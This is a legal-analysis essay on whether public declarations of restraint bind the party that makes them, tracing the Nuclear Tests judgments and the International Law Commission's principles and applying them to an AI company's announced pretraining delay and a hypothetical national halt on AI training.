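# Whether unilateral public declarations of restraint bind the party that makes them

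## What a declaration of restraint is and what it would mean for it to bind

Governments and companies sometimes publicly announce that they will stop, postpone or forgo something dangerous without being promised anything in return. States have made such declarations about nuclear tests, producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons) and missiles that destroy satellites. More recently, AI companies have made them about their most capable models. Whether a declaration creates a legal duty depends on who made it, what the words meant and which body of law applies, and the answer can differ sharply between a state and a company.

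In 1974 France, which was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific, said in a series of public statements that that summer's atmospheric tests would be its last. Australia and New Zealand had already taken France to court. That December the International Court of Justice (1974), the UN court that decides disputes between states, held in New Zealand's case that the statements were an undertaking with legal effect, although France had signed nothing and received nothing in exchange.

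On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

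On the Court's reading, France could not have changed its mind and resumed testing the next day without committing a legal wrong, at least once the last of its statements was out in October 1974. For Anthropic, resuming training would very probably not itself have been a legal wrong, because Amodei reported a decision and did not promise anybody to stick to it. His post, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), reads: "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, and a listed company that misleads investors about its plans may be liable under securities law. But the wrong would then be misleading investors, and it would not give anyone a right to have the chips stay idle.

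### The terms

A *unilateral declaration* is a public statement of what the speaker will or will not do, made without anyone promising anything in return. The state or company that makes it is the *declarant*. The declaration often announces a pause or moratorium, meaning a halt to some activity for a fixed time, until a condition is met, or with no stated end.

International lawyers use the phrase more narrowly. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that works on codifying international law, began work on the subject in the late 1990s and finished in 2006 with ten principles. These *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* cover only formal declarations that a state makes intending to create obligations under international law. The UN General Assembly "took note" of the principles and commended their dissemination, according to the Commission's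 record of the topic, but that did not make them law, and they are not a treaty. Their authority comes mostly from how closely they follow the Court's judgments, especially those of 1974.

The *addressee* is the party to whom the declarant speaks, which may be one state, several, or all of them. Cuba once offered vaccines to Uruguay alone, while Egypt addressed its 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal to the whole international community. When the King of Jordan gave up his country's claims to the West Bank in 1988, he was addressing the world, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization at once. The International Law Commission gives these three examples in its commentary, where it also advises particular caution about finding legal effects in a declaration with no specific addressee, and declared pauses often have none.

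A declaration is *legally binding* if it creates a duty whose breach is a legal wrong, whether or not any court can hear the case. A *political commitment* is a declaration that its maker means to follow without taking on a legal duty. Simon Cleobury, an arms-control specialist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, classes moratoria as political commitments in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), a commentary for the Singapore think tank RSIS. He adds that most states, once politically committed, treat a moratorium as having the same effect as a legal obligation. His classification seems to fit what governments usually intend, but it does not always hold in law. In 1974 the Court found a binding undertaking in a halt of this kind, so the label "moratorium" does not by itself determine whether a declaration is legally binding.

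*Revocation* is a declarant's withdrawal of its declaration, and the difference between political and binding commitments matters most in practice when a declarant attempts it. Cleobury writes that states can revoke their moratoria at any time, which is true if the commitment is political. If it is binding, the International Law Commission's tenth principle rules out arbitrary revocation but leaves room for withdrawal on good grounds, such as a fundamental change of circumstances.

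The last term, *estoppel*, is a rule that stops a party from going back on a clear statement on which another has relied to its loss. Estoppel and the rule on binding declarations can both hold a state to its word, but a complainant has to prove different things under each. The declarant's intention decides whether a declaration is binding, and the International Court of Justice said in 1974 that other states did not need to promise anything in return, accept the declaration or even reply. Estoppel requires the other side to have relied on the statement. Under a test quoted in *Estoppel y derecho internacional público* (2024), the statement must have led the complaining state to act to its detriment, suffer some prejudice or confer a benefit on the speaker, and that state must have had a right to rely on it.

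If one government announces a year's halt to large AI training runs and its neighbour shelves a training programme in response, the neighbour could argue that the announcement was a binding declaration. The shelved programme would support that argument but would not be essential to it. If the neighbour argued estoppel instead, it would have to show that it relied on the announcement to its detriment, and the first government's private intentions would matter much less. Estoppel claims often fail because the claimant cannot show this reliance. Bolivia argued that Chile was bound by its repeated expressions of willingness to negotiate over access to the Pacific. The International Court of Justice (2018) rejected the claim because the expressions implied no obligation to negotiate and Bolivia had not relied on them to its detriment. The two arguments are harder to separate in practice, and the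 International Law Commission conceded that it is often difficult to tell whether a legal effect comes from the intent a state expressed or from the expectations its conduct raised.

### Duty, enforcement and compliance

Arguments about declared pauses tend to conflate whether a duty exists, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether the declarant will keep its word. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

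France's case shows that a duty can exist without being enforced. France did not appear before the International Court of Justice, and in January 1974 it had denounced the treaty on which the applicants relied for jurisdiction. The Court still found that France had made a binding undertaking, but it did not order France to comply. It declined to consider what would follow if France broke the undertaking, on the ground that contemplating non-compliance was not its function, and allowed New Zealand to return if the basis of the judgment changed.

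Parties also often keep to their declarations without acknowledging any duty to do so. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have declared moratoria on nuclear testing, and political pressure can help sustain these without a court's involvement. Cleobury argues that such a moratorium gains value the longer a state adheres to it. Refraining from tests has become an international norm, he writes, so going back on the moratorium would now be much more politically damaging.

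A declaration of restraint can be legally binding even if no court could hear a complaint about it. A long record of restraint does not prove a legal duty, because the declarant may have had no reason to act otherwise. A rival deciding whether to slow down too will care most about what the declarant is going to do, but the legal answer is still useful to it, because a state that breaks a legal duty exposes itself to claims and responses that do not arise when it merely disappoints people.

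### The Court in The Hague and the limits of its rule

The International Court of Justice describes itself as the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It decides disputes between states and gives advisory opinions when authorised UN bodies ask for them. Its judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. If the losing state ignores a judgment, the other party can ask the Security Council to enforce it (Congressional Research Service, *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, 2025).

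The Court differs from a national court in that it cannot summon anyone who has not agreed to its authority. States are sovereign and free to choose how they settle their disputes, so both sides have to consent before the judges can hear a case, and the judges cannot open one on their own initiative. A state can give consent in three ways:

- It can sign a special agreement with its opponent to submit a dispute that already exists.
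- It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. More than 300 treaties contain one.
- It can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same, and it may attach reservations that limit the duration or exclude certain kinds of dispute.

Northeastern University School of Law's *International Court of Justice* counted 73 states that had made the general declaration as of November 2021, well under half of the UN's 193 members. The United States made one in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service; most cases involving the United States have rested on treaty clauses. A state that wanted to sue over a broken American promise would therefore need either a treaty clause covering the subject or American consent.

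Companies and other private bodies cannot bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and nobody can bring a case there against a company. A government can take up the grievance of one of its companies against another state, but the dispute is then between the two states.

The lack of a court would not alone show that a company's declaration creates no duty under international law, since it affects only enforcement. The better reason is that the rule concerns declarations by states. In 1974 the Court derived their binding force from good faith, the same principle that makes treaties binding, and from the trust that relations among states require. The International Law Commission likewise ties the capacity to make a binding declaration to the capacity to conclude treaties, which every state has. Anthropic cannot conclude a treaty with New Zealand, and nothing in the 1974 judgments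 suggests that it could bind itself to New Zealand by an announcement. National law determines what it owes and to whom. This would change if a government ordered the company's pause or publicly adopted it as its own policy, because the declarant would then be a state.

### Why a halt to training is hard to see

The AI models at issue consist largely of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips and usually weeks or months. Developers then refine the model in further stages, for instance by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. *Frontier AI training* is the computation, across all these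 stages, that produces models at least as capable as the best existing ones.

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere because it scatters radioactive debris across borders. In a note quoted by the International Court of Justice, New Zealand's embassy in Paris wrote on 17 June 1974 that it had good reason to believe France had carried out a test the day before. A data centre releases nothing comparable. Outsiders can photograph the building and estimate how much power it draws, but this may not show whether a new model is being pretrained, because the same chips can also serve customers of the old one.

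A delay is even harder to check than a halt because there are two dates to establish. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post about Anthropic's announcement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. It is also hard to check what has stopped. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued during the delay. The company itself therefore decides which work the delay covers, and it has much more room to do so than a state that pledges to stop nuclear explosions.

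The blog post goes somewhat too far in suggesting that no one can audit the calendar. Outsiders can if the company lets them. WPXI reports that Anthropic had recently invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to review internal data and interview staff. Tech Trenches accepts that something on the calendar probably did move, because Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay and a false statement there carries legal risk. Still, both checks depend on what the company chooses to show or write down. Anthropic made much the same point in June 2026, when it floated a coordinated slowdown. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, it said there would have to be a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed.

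Among military moratoria, the closer parallel is probably a halt to producing fissile material. Cleobury notes that a nuclear test would be an obvious breach, whereas it is hard to know whether states that have declared a halt to fissile production have really stopped. The duty still applies when a breach can be hidden, but others are less likely to complain about the breach, which removes some of the declarant's reason to comply.

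### The order of the questions

The first legal question is who made the declaration, because the later questions don't matter if the speaker cannot commit the state. Under the International Law Commission's principles, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a state by virtue of the office, while other representatives can do so only within their own field and with authority. Amodei, who published his essay on a personal blog, cannot commit the United States.

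If the speaker could bind the state, the next question is whether the words were clear and specific enough to do so. The Court reads narrowly any statement that limits a state's freedom of action. A state that was bound may still have had good grounds to withdraw its declaration. If the duty remains, the last questions are who may complain of a breach and where, and only then does consent to the Court's jurisdiction matter. For a company, international law stops applying at the first step. National contract, consumer and securities law, along with any AI statutes that apply where the company does business, then determine what the words meant, whether the company could withdraw them and who could complain.

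## How France's promise to stop nuclear tests became binding

Long before the French statements of 1974, an international court held a state to a spoken assurance in a dispute over Greenland. In July 1919 Denmark offered not to object at the coming peace conference to Norway's claim to Spitsbergen, an Arctic island group, if Norway did not oppose Denmark's claim to all of Greenland. According to the encyclopedia article *Ihlen Declaration*, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, answered on 22 July that his government would make no difficulties in the settlement of the question.

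In July 1931 Norway nevertheless proclaimed that it had occupied parts of Eastern Greenland, and Denmark sued before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court. Denmark won by 12 votes to 2, as the Evening Post reported in *Norway and Denmark* (1933). The ruling, *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), rested partly on Denmark's exercise of authority over the island and partly on Norway's commitments, including Ihlen's. The judges held that a foreign minister's reply to another government binds his country if the subject falls within his responsibilities.

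Ihlen's answer, which looks like a binding unilateral declaration, was arguably half of a bargain. Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, an editorial comment for the American Journal of International Law, pointed out that the Danish inquiry included a promise about Spitsbergen, and that the link between the two statements helped to influence the judges. The judges were not very specific about how much the Danish promise mattered, but Franck had no doubt they were impressed that Denmark had relied on Ihlen's word and gone ahead with its projects in Greenland. The case therefore offers little guidance on whether a state is bound when it speaks to the whole world, asks for nothing and has not yet led anyone to change their plans. France was in roughly that position in 1974.

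### The two applications and France's absence

France exploded nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand complained that fallout reached their territory, but France maintained that the amounts were negligible.

Australia and New Zealand each filed suit against France at the International Court of Justice on 9 May 1973. In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), Australia asked the court to declare that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific would be inconsistent with international law, and to order France to hold no more of them. In *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), New Zealand asked only for a declaration that French nuclear tests causing radioactive fallout in the region violated its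 rights, and that any further such tests would do so too. New Zealand did not limit this request to atmospheric tests, and it tried to rely on that in 1995.

France replied by letter within a week that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction. It appointed no representative, filed no pleadings and sent nobody to the hearings. It argued that the 1928 treaty on which the applicants relied had lapsed with the League of Nations, and that its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction excluded disputes about activities connected with national defence. On 22 June 1973 the Court issued interim measures under which France was to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory. The Court also told the parties to argue first about jurisdiction and admissibility, so neither applicant ever argued in full that the tests were unlawful. France held one series of atmospheric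 tests in July and August 1973 and another from June to September 1974. Australia told the Court that this was a clear and deliberate breach of the interim order.

### What French officials said

While the second of these series was being prepared and carried out, French officials began to talk about what would follow it. The International Court of Justice collected seven statements:

| Date in 1974 | Speaker and occasion | Statement |
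|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Office of the President, press communiqué | After the summer's series, France would be "in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions" |
| 10 June | French Embassy in Wellington, note to New Zealand's foreign ministry | The coming atmospheric tests "will, in the normal course of events, be the last of this type" |
| 1 July | President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, letter to New Zealand's prime minister | The move to underground tests was "a new element", whose importance he trusted New Zealand would notice |
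| 25 July | The President, press conference | He had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last" |
| 16 August | Minister of Defence, television interview | The government had done its best to ensure that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 25 September | Minister for Foreign Affairs, UN General Assembly | France could now continue its programme underground and had "taken steps to do so as early as next year" |
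| 11 October | Minister of Defence, press conference | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and France was ready to test underground |

No official explicitly promised or undertook anything in these passages. The officials gave a technical reason for the change, that the weapons programme had reached a stage at which underground testing would be enough. Even the President's remark of 25 July, the most categorical of the seven, came while he was explaining that his ministers had known of his intentions.

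The phrase "in the normal course of events" was the most disputed part of France's promise. The day after receiving the embassy's note, New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, replied that this was not an unqualified renunciation, and New Zealand's lawyers treated the phrase as an escape clause. At the press conference on 11 October, someone pointed out to France's Minister of Defence that he had left the phrase out, and he agreed. The Court concluded from that exchange and the President's statement of 25 July that any reservation the phrase had implied no longer applied.

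The applicants were still not satisfied. Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, told the Senate in September that the French foreign minister's speech fell far short of a commitment and that Australia had no legal protection if France decided to test again. On 1 November New Zealand's new prime minister, Bill Rowling, said that France had left open the option of further atmospheric tests and that the dispute would persist until New Zealand had an assurance that such testing had ended for good.

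### How the Court found a duty

The International Court of Justice set out the law in paragraphs 43 to 46 of the Australian judgment and then applied it to France. The New Zealand judgment is almost identical on these points.

Under paragraph 43, a public declaration binds a state that intends to be bound, even outside any negotiation and without any promise, acceptance or reply from other states. The Court reasoned that requiring any of these would contradict the strictly unilateral nature of the act. This is the main way the judgment goes further than Ihlen's case.

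Paragraph 44 limits the rule, because many unilateral acts create no obligation. A court has to interpret the statement to find out whether the state meant to bind itself, and it has to interpret narrowly any statement that would limit the state's freedom of action.

In paragraph 45 the Court held that a spoken statement can bind as well as a written one. It drew on its 1961 ruling in the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case, which held that when the law prescribes no form, states may choose any form that makes their intention clear. This mattered because four of the seven French statements were spoken, two of them at press conferences and one on television.

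In paragraph 46, the Court based the duty to keep a unilateral declaration on good faith, as it did the duty to keep treaties. It concluded that other states are entitled to require the declaring state to respect that duty, so they gain a legal right even if they have promised nothing themselves.

Australia had read the French statements as leaving France free. In paragraph 48, the Court held that it must form its own view of what a state intended by its declaration, and that it could not be bound by the opinion of another state that had no part in drafting it. In paragraph 49, it gave most weight to the President's statements, because the public statements of a head of state are acts of the state in its international relations. It treated his statements and those of the ministers under his authority as a whole, so the firmer ones could make up for the weaker ones, such as the Minister of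 Defence's remark in August that the government had done its best.

In paragraph 50, the Court found that France had made the statements publicly and *erga omnes*, meaning towards all states, even though it had also sent some of them directly to the applicants. The Court presumed that French officials had the pending cases in mind when they spoke, although France had refused to take part in them.

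The Court concluded in paragraph 51 that France had given an undertaking to the international community, and that it must have assumed other states might take note of its statements and rely on them. The Court added that France had not implicitly kept an "arbitrary power of reconsideration", and that the terms of its public statements set the precise limits of the obligation.

### Why the applicants got no ruling on the tests

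The International Court of Justice ended both cases on the basis of the duty it had found. In January 1973 Australia had asked France for a formal assurance that it would hold no more atmospheric tests in the Pacific. Kirk had written to the French President that May that ending such tests was the one question at issue between their countries. From this and similar evidence, the judges concluded that both governments wanted the tests to stop, and that a declaration of illegality was only a means to that end. Since France was now obliged to stop, both had achieved their aim. The Court therefore held, by nine votes to six, that the dispute had disappeared and there was nothing left to decide.

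The applicants' complaints that France had given them no firm assurance worked against them. Each time Murphy or Rowling made this complaint, he implied that such an assurance would be enough. The Court agreed that it would settle the matter, and found that France had already given one.

The Court's formal decision in each judgment was only that the claim no longer had any object. France's obligation appears in the reasoning. The Court did not decide whether atmospheric tests were lawful, either in general or in the case of those France had carried out since the suits began. France had consistently maintained that its tests violated no rule, and the Court neither accepted nor rejected that position. The interim measures lapsed on the day of the judgments.

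The judges also never decided whether they had jurisdiction over the original dispute. They first settled whether there was still a dispute, relying on an "inherent" jurisdiction that, in their view, a court has simply because it exists as a judicial body.

### The case against the judgment

Four of the six dissenters, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974), argued in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that the Court had rewritten Australia's claim while purporting to interpret it. Australia had said in its application that it would request an order only if France did not undertake to stop testing once the Court declared the tests illegal. The declaration was therefore the main request and the order was the fallback, but the majority read them the other way round. New Zealand's application fits the dissenters' argument even better, because it did not ask for an order at all.

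Statements both governments had made outside their formal claims supported the majority's reading. New Zealand's attorney-general had told the Court in July 1974 that his government wanted the tests to stop and was not seeking compensation. But the four judges replied persuasively that a government can ask its opponent for an assurance during a lawsuit without giving up the rest of its claim. Australia and New Zealand could have withdrawn their cases if they had thought their aims achieved, but neither did.

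Onyeama and colleagues counted twelve tests that France held in 1973 and 1974, after Australia had filed its application. France's promise about 1975 and later could not settle whether those tests had been lawful. A court declaration that they were unlawful would itself have been a form of redress. Australia might also have used it later to claim damages, since it had said only that it did not intend to seek them "at the present time".

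The dissenters also thought that France's promise gave Australia less security than a ruling would have. If atmospheric tests broke a general rule of international law, France could not escape the rule by changing its policy. The scope and duration of an obligation that came from France's own statements depended entirely on the words France had chosen.

The dissenters' strongest objection was procedural. The Court had told the parties to argue about jurisdiction and admissibility, but then decided the cases on the meaning of the French statements, which it had not asked anyone to argue. Four of the seven statements, including the two the judges relied on most, were made after the hearings had closed. The majority thought reopening the hearings would serve no useful purpose, because the applicants had commented on the statements in public. That is a weak justification when the legal effect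 of those statements decided the whole case. France was not heard on the point either. It had chosen not to appear, but the dissenters thought the Court should at least have notified it before ruling on its obligations.

Onyeama and colleagues also saw a contradiction in the result. If the Court's inherent jurisdiction was enough for it to find that France had to stop testing, they could not see why it was not also enough for the Court to declare further tests unlawful and prohibit them. The majority would presumably have replied that it had found no remaining dispute on which to make such an order, but that reply depends on the narrow reading of the claims that the dissenters rejected.

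These objections are mostly about whether the finding should have ended the cases, so they do little to weaken the rule that a state can bind itself by a public declaration. The more serious doubts about the rule concern reliance and intention.

Franck noticed that nobody had relied on the French statements. Common lawyers are used to enforcing a one-sided promise only if somebody has acted on it, and Australia and New Zealand had instead pressed on with their suits. If anyone relied on France's word, he wrote, it was the Court, which gave up the case because of it. He considered whether the applicants' willingness to accept a firm assurance might count as constructive reliance, but saw difficulties with that too. Without a reliance requirement, a promise would bind as soon as a state made it. This caused him "mild distress", partly because it might prevent a state from withdrawing a promise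 that had not yet affected anybody. On the whole he still welcomed the decision, because states could miscalculate their way into nuclear war and he thought it valuable for governments to be able to take each other's announcements seriously.

The complaint about intention is harder to answer. The Court based the obligation on France's intention to be bound, and there are several reasons to doubt that France had one. It had earlier refused to give Australia the undertaking it now supposedly gave to the whole world. It denied that any rule required it to stop, and in January 1974 it had withdrawn from the treaty that the applicants were using to sue it. Its officials' statements described a technical plan. The Minister of Defence's final statement was only about 1975, yet the judges derived from the statements as a whole an obligation, with no end date, to hold no further atmospheric tests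 in the South Pacific. This is difficult to reconcile with the narrow interpretation they had just called for in paragraph 44.

Critics can also cite Franck, who described the judgment as a way to avoid confrontation with France and, indirectly, with China, which was also testing in the atmosphere. Both countries might well have ignored a ruling that such tests were illegal. By finding that France had already promised to stop, the Court could give the applicants most of what they wanted without having to find out whether France would obey such a ruling.

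### What can be said for it

In law, "intention" need not mean what a speaker privately had in mind. Franck argued that a person who speaks for a state must be taken to intend the natural consequences of his words, just as the law assumes that people intend the natural consequences of their acts. On this view, the test is whether states with an interest in the matter could reasonably have understood the statement as a commitment. A test based only on private intention would make the rule nearly useless, because a government that regretted its declaration could always say it had never meant to be bound.

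France does fairly badly under this test. Its President and two of its ministers publicly said the same thing over several months, while two states were suing over the tests. The International Court of Justice stressed that the embassy's note of 10 June expressed the hope that New Zealand would take the information into consideration. An embassy would have little reason to write that unless it wanted the other government to act differently. The Minister of Defence had a chance to restore the qualification in October but did not.

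Australia and New Zealand, the two states most concerned, said at the time that they did not see a commitment. Their denials deserve somewhat less weight because they wanted a ruling on the legality of the tests, and conceding that France had promised to stop would have weakened their case. Franck thought that their scepticism may have been good legal tactics. By January 1975, according to a *Le Monde* report he cited, Australia's prime minister accepted that the French President's statement was binding, but the Court had already ruled that it was.

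Australia and New Zealand may not have lost much when the Court avoided ruling on whether the tests were lawful. Franck thought a majority might have held that the treaty banning atmospheric tests did not bind countries that had never signed it, and that no general rule of customary law prohibited such tests. Even if the judges had accepted a general duty not to injure other countries, they might have found no convincing proof of harm from the French tests alone. The two countries could have fought the case for years and received a judgment that the tests were lawful.

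The rule in paragraphs 43 to 46 seems sound, but the finding that France had bound itself seems generous. A lawyer can confidently cite the judgment as authority that a public promise may bind a state that receives nothing in exchange. It is riskier to rely on it for how little a government has to say before it is bound. Franck himself went quite far in treating assurances as binding. He argued that President Nixon's assurance to South Vietnam's President Thieu, that the United States would "react vigorously" to a new northern offensive, had legally bound the United States whatever Congress later decided. Thieu had at least relied on that assurance, which was part of why he agreed to the Paris peace accords, whereas the French case involved no such reliance.

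### New Zealand's return in 1995

On 13 June 1995 France announced a final series of eight underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific, to begin that September. France had left the 1928 treaty long before, so New Zealand tried to revive the old case instead of bringing a new one. The 1974 judgment allowed New Zealand to request an examination of the situation if something affected the judgment's basis, and it filed such a request on 21 August. France carried out the first test on 5 September, six days before the hearings opened.

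New Zealand argued that the basis of the 1974 judgment was wider than France's promise to stop atmospheric tests. Its original claim had covered radioactive contamination from any kind of nuclear test. In 1974, it said, everybody had assumed that moving the tests underground would end the contamination, but newer evidence suggested otherwise. It argued that repeated explosions had weakened Mururoa, and that further ones might split the atoll open and release accumulated waste into the sea. New Zealand also argued that environmental law had developed since 1974 and now required France to assess the risks before testing.

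France replied that its 1974 commitment had two inseparable parts, an end to atmospheric tests and a move to underground ones. It argued that resuming underground tests could hardly upset a judgment that rested on France's announcement that it would hold them. The wording of the 1974 statements gave this argument strong support, since five of the seven mentioned the move underground and France had never suggested that it would give up testing altogether. France now spoke freely of its "commitment", although in 1973 it had denied that the Court had jurisdiction over the matter. By 1995 it had good reason to use the term, because the commitment as the Court had defined it did not cover the new tests.

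New Zealand lost *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995) at the International Court of Justice by twelve votes to three. The Court accepted that its earlier judgment had created a special procedure, separate from the ordinary ways of starting or revising a case, but New Zealand could use it only if the basis of that judgment had been affected. The basis was France's undertaking to hold no further atmospheric tests. Only resuming those tests could have affected it, and France had not done so.

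The Court's reading of New Zealand's claim had ended the case in 1974, and it therefore also kept the case closed in 1995. In paragraph 29 of the 1974 judgment, the Court had interpreted the application as covering only atmospheric tests, although New Zealand had not worded it that way. New Zealand's embassy had written to France in June 1974 that the planned move underground did not affect its fundamental opposition to all nuclear testing. In 1995, the Court held that it could only analyse the 1974 judgment and could not reconsider whether New Zealand had originally wanted more. For the same reason, it refused to consider the evidence about the atoll or the newer environmental rules.

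Andrew Kelly of Reuters reported that the French foreign minister, Hervé de Charette, called the outcome a victory for "good sense". New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, answered that the decision was purely technical and had no bearing on the merits of French testing. Bolger was right on the law, because New Zealand had relied only on the 1974 judgment to bring its case, and the Court ruled that this judgment did not cover underground tests. The Court expressly left untouched the duty of states to protect the natural environment.

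## Testing whether a state's words were meant to bind it

The 1974 judgments made a state's intention decisive but gave little guidance on how to determine it. The International Law Commission's ten *Guiding Principles* of 2006 supply some of that guidance. Together with the Court's later cases, they amount to a test that few declarations pass. Since 1974 the Court has accepted several assurances that governments gave it during a case, but it seems never again to have held a state to an announcement made outside the courtroom.

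### Why ten years of work produced only principles

The International Law Commission usually writes "draft articles", numbered rules precise enough for states to turn into a treaty, and it began this topic that way. Víctor Rodríguez Cedeño, the member in charge, wrote nine reports between 1998 and 2006. According to the Commission's record of the topic, he proposed seven draft articles in the second report, then dropped two and rewrote the other five a year later. His sixth report dealt with one kind of unilateral act, the recognition of other states, and his eighth consisted mostly of examples. In the ninth he proposed guiding principles instead of articles, and the Commission adopted its own set of ten in August 2006.

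The *Ninth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2006) records several objections to codifying the law on such acts. Ian Brownlie and Martti Koskenniemi, two other members of the International Law Commission, thought unilateral acts too varied and complex for draft articles, because so much depended on the setting. The United Kingdom wanted the Commission to set the topic aside, and the United States doubted that such acts could be codified. There was also little state practice to codify. The UN General Assembly asked governments for information every year from 1999 to 2005, which suggests that they sent little.

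The International Law Commission (2006) partly attributed disagreement over what counts as a unilateral act to differences among legal cultures. Some lawyers think a unilateral act exists only if a state expressly shows that it wants to be bound, while others include any conduct that has legal effects. The Commission limited its work to formal declarations but noted that other behaviour, in some situations even silence, can also bind a state.

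Some members also worried that a precise code would go too far. According to Rodríguez Cedeño, Alain Pellet, who chaired the working group that prepared the final text, had warned that states must stay free to make political statements without fear of acquiring legal duties. A precise code might have made governments more careful about what they said, or given their opponents more grounds to sue.

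Because of this compromise, the principles list what a judge should consider without ranking the factors or setting how many must support the same conclusion. The only ground for invalidity they mention is conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state may depart. Rodríguez Cedeño's last report covered error, fraud, corruption and coercion, but the final text omits them. A government tricked by a rival's forged intelligence into declaring a pause would have to argue by analogy with the law of treaties that its declaration was invalid.

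### Applying the test

Suppose a country's technology minister says at a televised press conference that her government will halt all large AI training runs in the country for twelve months. No treaty requires the halt, and no other government has offered anything in return. Has she bound her country?

The principles apply only if the declaration stands on its own. The Commission excluded acts that states perform under an express authorisation in international law, such as fixing the extent of their territorial sea, because special rules already govern them. The Court's advisory opinion of July 2025 on climate change adds little to the test for a similar reason. Governments write their own national climate plans but submit them under the Paris Agreement, and the Court derived the duties surrounding the plans from that agreement rather than treating each plan as a free-standing promise. The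 minister's announcement has no treaty behind it, so any obligation would have to come from the announcement itself.

A technology minister lacks the automatic authority of a president or foreign minister, so her declaration can bind her state only if the state has authorised her to speak for it in her field. A state may still be bound even if its official broke domestic law. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. Colombian law later treated the note as void because he had lacked the authority to send it, but the International Law Commission observed that Colombia never challenged the commitment internationally. Some people argued that the King of Jordan exceeded his constitutional powers when he gave up the West Bank, but later domestic acts confirmed his decision.

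The first principle refers to declarations "publicly made". The commentary treats publicity as an important indication that a state meant to commit itself, though a private note can also bind if it concerns only the two governments involved. The form of a declaration hardly matters. *Unilateral Acts in the Age of Social Media* (2018), an article in the Oslo Law Review, describes the televised press conference as a source of obligations that did not exist a few decades earlier, and raises the same possibility for email and social media. The principles do not rule out a binding social media post, but it would be easier to dispute whether an official had considered a post as carefully as a diplomatic note.

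Publishing a decision at home may not be enough to bind a state. In 1995 Rwanda adopted a decree withdrawing all its reservations to treaties and printed it in its official journal. In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice held that the decree had not withdrawn Rwanda's reservation to the Genocide Convention, because Rwanda had never notified the other parties. That ruling applied a special rule about reservations, but a government that orders its own laboratories to stop training has not obviously told other states anything either. A complainant would therefore want to find a statement addressed to other states.

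The minister has named no addressee, which calls for extra caution before treating her words as binding. The choice of addressee also affects who may complain. A declaration cannot impose duties on other states unless they clearly accept them, so the minister cannot oblige neighbouring countries to stop training as well, but she may still influence them. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf. Other states did not strictly accept his proclamation, but they made similar claims, and by 1958 the substance of his claim was in a treaty.

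**The terms must be clear and specific.** A listener must be able to tell from the minister's words what her government will do, though she does not have to say "undertake" or "solemnly promise". "Twelve months" is specific, but "large" needs a threshold, and "halt" leaves open whether runs already under way may finish. If she says that her government "supports" or "is ready to consider" a halt, she has probably only described a policy.

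The same sentence can be a commitment in a reply to another government but rhetoric at a party conference, so judges look at what prompted the statement and whether the state had a more usual way of binding itself. The Commission found such circumstances particularly important for Egypt's declaration on the Suez Canal and Jordan's on the West Bank.

**Reactions.** The case that the minister made a commitment is stronger if other governments publicly take note of it, and weaker if they object or express doubt. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements about their nuclear weapons and countries without any at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva. Many of the countries without nuclear weapons doubted that the statements bound anybody, and the International Law Commission said in a footnote that the wording showed they were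 right.

This step is hard to reconcile with the 1974 judgments, which contradicted what Australia and New Zealand had said about the French statements. The best way to reconcile them is probably to treat reactions only as evidence of how a reasonable government would have understood the words, and as weaker evidence when they come from a litigant.

The seventh principle says that if the scope of an obligation is in doubt, a court must interpret it restrictively. In the 1974 judgments, however, this rule comes directly after the statement that not all unilateral acts create obligations. Scholars including Christian Eckart and Alexander Orakhelashvili therefore argue that the presumption in favour of the state applies only when a court is deciding whether a duty exists, and that once the court has found one, it should interpret that duty like any other.

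The disagreement would matter for a training pause if the minister had clearly bound her country to stop "training" and her government later claimed that she meant only pretraining, not reinforcement learning. A restrictive reading of scope would favour the government. On the other view, a court would ask what "training" ordinarily means in that context and would probably find that it covers reinforcement learning. The critics have the better reading of the 1974 judgments, but the Commission's text refers expressly to scope, and a government's lawyers would certainly quote it.

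### Four declarations that did not bind

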